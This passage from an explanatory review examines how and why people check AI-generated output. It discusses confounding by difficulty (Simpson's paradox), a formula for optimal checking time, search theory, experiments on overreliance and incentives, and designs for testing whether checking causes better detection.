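These correlations could arise because conscientious people both check more and choose better. The experiment's randomized warning is a better test of cause. Kupfer and colleagues warned about a third of the participants that similar systems had made errors and told them to check all relevant information. For the first job, this group opened 15.2 detailed pages on average, compared with 8.3 for people who received only basic instructions. But the warned group did not choose significantly more correct applicants for either job, averaging 4.39 against 4.10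 for the first and 4.39 against 4.46 for the second. It did rate its own decisions more highly.

This is weak evidence that checking doesn't help. Even if the strongest correlation were entirely causal, seven extra pages would raise the score by only about 0.25 applicants. With about 30 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.4, so the experiment was too small to detect an improvement that small.

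The score also mixes missed errors with wrong rejections. Participants had to choose five people, so anyone who picked an unsuitable applicant also turned down a suitable one.

### How difficulty can reverse the relation

People often check the things they find hard, and this can make checking look harmful when it helps. Suppose an AI system makes 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones. Checking raises the chance of catching an easy error from 70% to 90%, and a hard one from 10% to 30%. If people check 20 of the easy errors and 80 of the hard ones, they will on average catch 42 of the 100 errors they check and 58 of the 100 they don't.

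| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Not checked | 56 of 80 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Checking raises the share of errors people catch by 20 percentage points for both easy and hard errors. Overall, though, people catch only 42% of the errors they check and 58% of those they don't, because most of the checked errors are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

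The bias can also exaggerate the effect of checking. If people check 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, they catch 78% of the checked errors and 22% of the others. A researcher comparing these rates would conclude that checking raises the catch rate by 56 percentage points, nearly three times its real effect.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring difficulty separately. They could show the same items to another group who can't check them, sort the items by how often that group gets them right, and compare checked with unchecked items at each level of difficulty. This works only for difficulty that people share, and a claim about tax law may be hard for most readers but obvious to an accountant.

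Correct output should be analyzed the same way. People may be more likely to both check and reject true claims that sound surprising. If so, checking would appear to cause false alarms.

### When less checking is reasonable

Someone who checks very little may be making a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for how many minutes a person should spend checking an AI draft:

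*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

- *V* is the best checking time, in minutes.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one.
- *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- *c* is the cost of an error that gets through, in minutes of later work.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error found in the check.
- *q*₀ is the error rate at or below which checking isn't worth the time.
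- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula assumes that the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*). Each minute of checking is therefore less productive than the one before. With a *k* of 5, a person finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and another 23% in the next five. The formula comes from the condition that a person should stop when one more minute of checking would save, on average, one minute of later work.

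Suppose *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, so an undetected error wastes ten hours. Then *q*₀ is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts still wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A person who catches 15% of errors may therefore be checking just as sensibly as one who catches 92%. Until the AI is accurate enough to go unchecked, making it more accurate saves time but doesn't change the share of finished drafts that contain errors.

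The formula also shows that differences in skill can reverse the relation between effort and detection, so that people who check for longer catch fewer errors. At an error rate of 10%, someone who takes one minute on average to find an error should check for 4.1 minutes, and would then catch 98% of errors. Someone who takes 20 minutes on average to find an error should check for 21.6 minutes, and would then catch only 66%.

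If an AI's true error rate is 10% and a person believes it is 1%, they will check each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5% of their drafts will still be wrong instead of 0.85%. Lijo calculates that trusting the AI too much by a factor of ten leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with about 7 minutes for trusting it too little by the same factor. A person also needs evidence before they stop checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

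#### Assumptions and older roots

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs are sound, and that the person sets a checking time in advance to minimise total time, including time lost later to a missed error. The calculation for a correctly informed person also assumes they know the error rate. If people instead stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts still faulty after checking is no longer quite constant, falling from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%.

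The model leaves out false alarms, so it can't show whether longer checking makes people reject more correct output. It also implies that enough time will reveal any error. The Berlin operators who looked directly at a contradiction and missed it are a counterexample.

The mathematics comes from the search for submarines. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) traces search theory to work in the US Navy during the Second World War by Bernard Koopman, among others. Koopman studied how to divide limited search effort among the places where a target might be. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the exponential assumption as fairly realistic for many military uses but a poor fit for others. The assumption suits a reader who looks steadily through a draft with no idea where the error is better than one who has a list of nine figures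 to confirm, because the second reader's search ends once the list is checked.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that an operator monitoring an automated system is complacent only if they check it less often than the best possible strategy requires. Missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator following the best strategy can miss one while looking elsewhere.

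*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets such a standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Its best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in Lijo's model the best checking time falls as the AI improves. Whether someone counts as checking too little can therefore depend on which model of the task a researcher uses.

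### Experiments on the cost of checking

Lijo's model predicts that easier checking can reduce both effort and errors. If a better display halved *k* to 2.5 minutes, a person facing a 10% error rate should check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and half as many errors would get through.

The maze experiments that Stanford HAI describes tested whether people respond to the effort of checking in this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

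The researchers varied maze size and the form of the explanation. With no explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route clearly reduced overreliance only on the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve by hand. A version of the highlight that changed colour once a wrong route crossed a wall eliminated overreliance, but only 15 people saw it.

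In another of the experiments, 114 people each solved some hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 and others for $0.50, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their potential pay to get explanations that were easier to use.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The randomized design supports this. Checking probably explains how effort and benefit affected reliance, but the researchers recorded only which answers people accepted, not whether they traced the route. In an exploratory analysis, highlighted routes also made people more accurate overall on hard mazes, so people were not just rejecting more advice.

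The result may not carry over to chatbots, because a line through a wall is visibly wrong, while a chatbot's explanation can be fluent and easy to read even when it is false.

### When the checker does not pay for the error

Lijo's formula includes all the time lost to an error, but a worker may consider only the time they will lose themselves. Suppose an error takes 600 minutes to clear up, and colleagues will do nine-tenths of the work. If the worker considers only their own 60 minutes, *q*₀ rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, and they have no reason to check a draft with a 10% error rate.

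*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between workers and the institutions that employ them. A worker can do a task manually, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. Checking takes effort, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error must redo the task. Workers choose whatever is best for themselves.

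An example based on the paper's illustrative values shows how this can harm the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Doing the task by hand takes 2 units of the worker's effort, and the institution bears 30% of that burden. The worker is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worthwhile.

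The extra 10 percentage points of success are worth 1.4 units to the worker, less than the effort they require, so the worker gains 0.6 units by handing the task over. The institution loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and saves only 0.6, for a net loss of 2.0 units, even though the worker has made no mistake about the AI's accuracy.

A better AI can make the outcome worse. If the AI succeeded 60% of the time, the worker would do the task by hand, because that would raise the success rate by 15 points to 75%, a gain worth 2.1 units to the worker. If the AI improved to 65%, the worker would hand the task over, and the success rate would fall to 65%.

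In the basic model, a small change in ability can make a worker switch abruptly from manual work to delegation. Huang and colleagues find that the switch is smoother if each additional share of work handed over carries a larger penalty, and that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check. The second result depends on rewarding real effort, because a bonus for opening sources could lead workers to click on them without reading.

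Huang and colleagues also estimate the model's quantities for one clinician who interpreted chest X-rays. From the time spent with the AI, they infer a checking effort of about 90% of the maximum, but they estimate that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The detection estimate depends on a difference of one case, because the clinician was fully correct on 15 of 38 cases with the AI and the AI alone was fully correct on 14. It also assumes that the clinician never overruled the AI when it was right. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

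### Designs that could show cause

#### Randomizing the cost of checking

Researchers can't randomly decide who checks carefully, but they can randomly make checking easier for some people. Suppose one group can open the relevant source with one click and another has to search for it, while both see the same output with the same planted errors.

| | One click | Search needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
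| Items checked | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Errors caught | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Correct items rejected | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

If easier access matters only because it increases checking, the extra 40 points of checking produced the extra 12 points of detection. For items that people check only when it is easy, checking therefore raises the detection rate by 30 points (12 ÷ 0.4) and the false alarm rate by 5 points (2 ÷ 0.4). This assumes that easier access increases checking equally for wrong and correct items. The calculation also fails if the link helps people who don't open it, for example because its address gives away the answer.

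Forcing people to slow down is not an equivalent test. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which making people think before accepting advice led them to reject more wrong recommendations, but also more right ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes the same weakness in several such interventions.

#### Randomizing the stakes

Financial stakes have had mixed effects. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, which the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for participants with nothing at stake, and answered 17% of the questions correctly instead of 10%.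 In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also found that a suitable incentive reduced overreliance. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced overreliance. For people who worked without assistance, it did raise accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the cases that the AI got wrong.

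Marcoccia and colleagues did not record how people checked the AI's advice, and because the AI was almost always wrong, participants could improve just by distrusting it. A better test would include both right and wrong advice and record how people check it. It would reward both correct acceptances and caught errors, because a bonus for caught errors alone would encourage people to reject everything.

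#### Randomizing the stated error rate

Researchers could also give two groups the same drafts and tell them different error rates. Lijo did this with AI reviewers instead of people. An AI model checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and 30% of the briefs had one wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong.

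In that experiment, all of the extra errors came from less checking, because the model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. People might not always do so, as the Berlin experiments show. The model also tended to check either everything or nothing, while Lijo's formula predicts that the amount of checking changes gradually. Only an experiment on people can show which pattern they follow.

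Such an experiment could borrow a question from Zheng and colleagues, who asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed the specific problem, suspected something without identifying it, or noticed nothing. The answers would help distinguish people who never became suspicious from those who did but didn't find the error.

#### Comparing the same person across items

If each person judges some items with easy checking and others with difficult checking, stable differences between people in skill and conscientiousness cancel out. Researchers should also rotate the items, so that each one appears in the easy condition for half the participants and in the difficult condition for the rest. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between the items could produce the reversal described above.

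Measuring the effect for one person takes many cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones give a standard error of about 0.25 for *d′*. Even with that many cases in each condition, a person's *d′* would have to change by about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Changes at work sometimes provide a similar comparison. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This is consistent with less checking leading to more wrong acceptances. But promotion can also change an examiner's duties and supervision. Researchers would also need to know how many good applications examiners rejected before and after promotion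 to tell whether they became worse judges or only more lenient ones.
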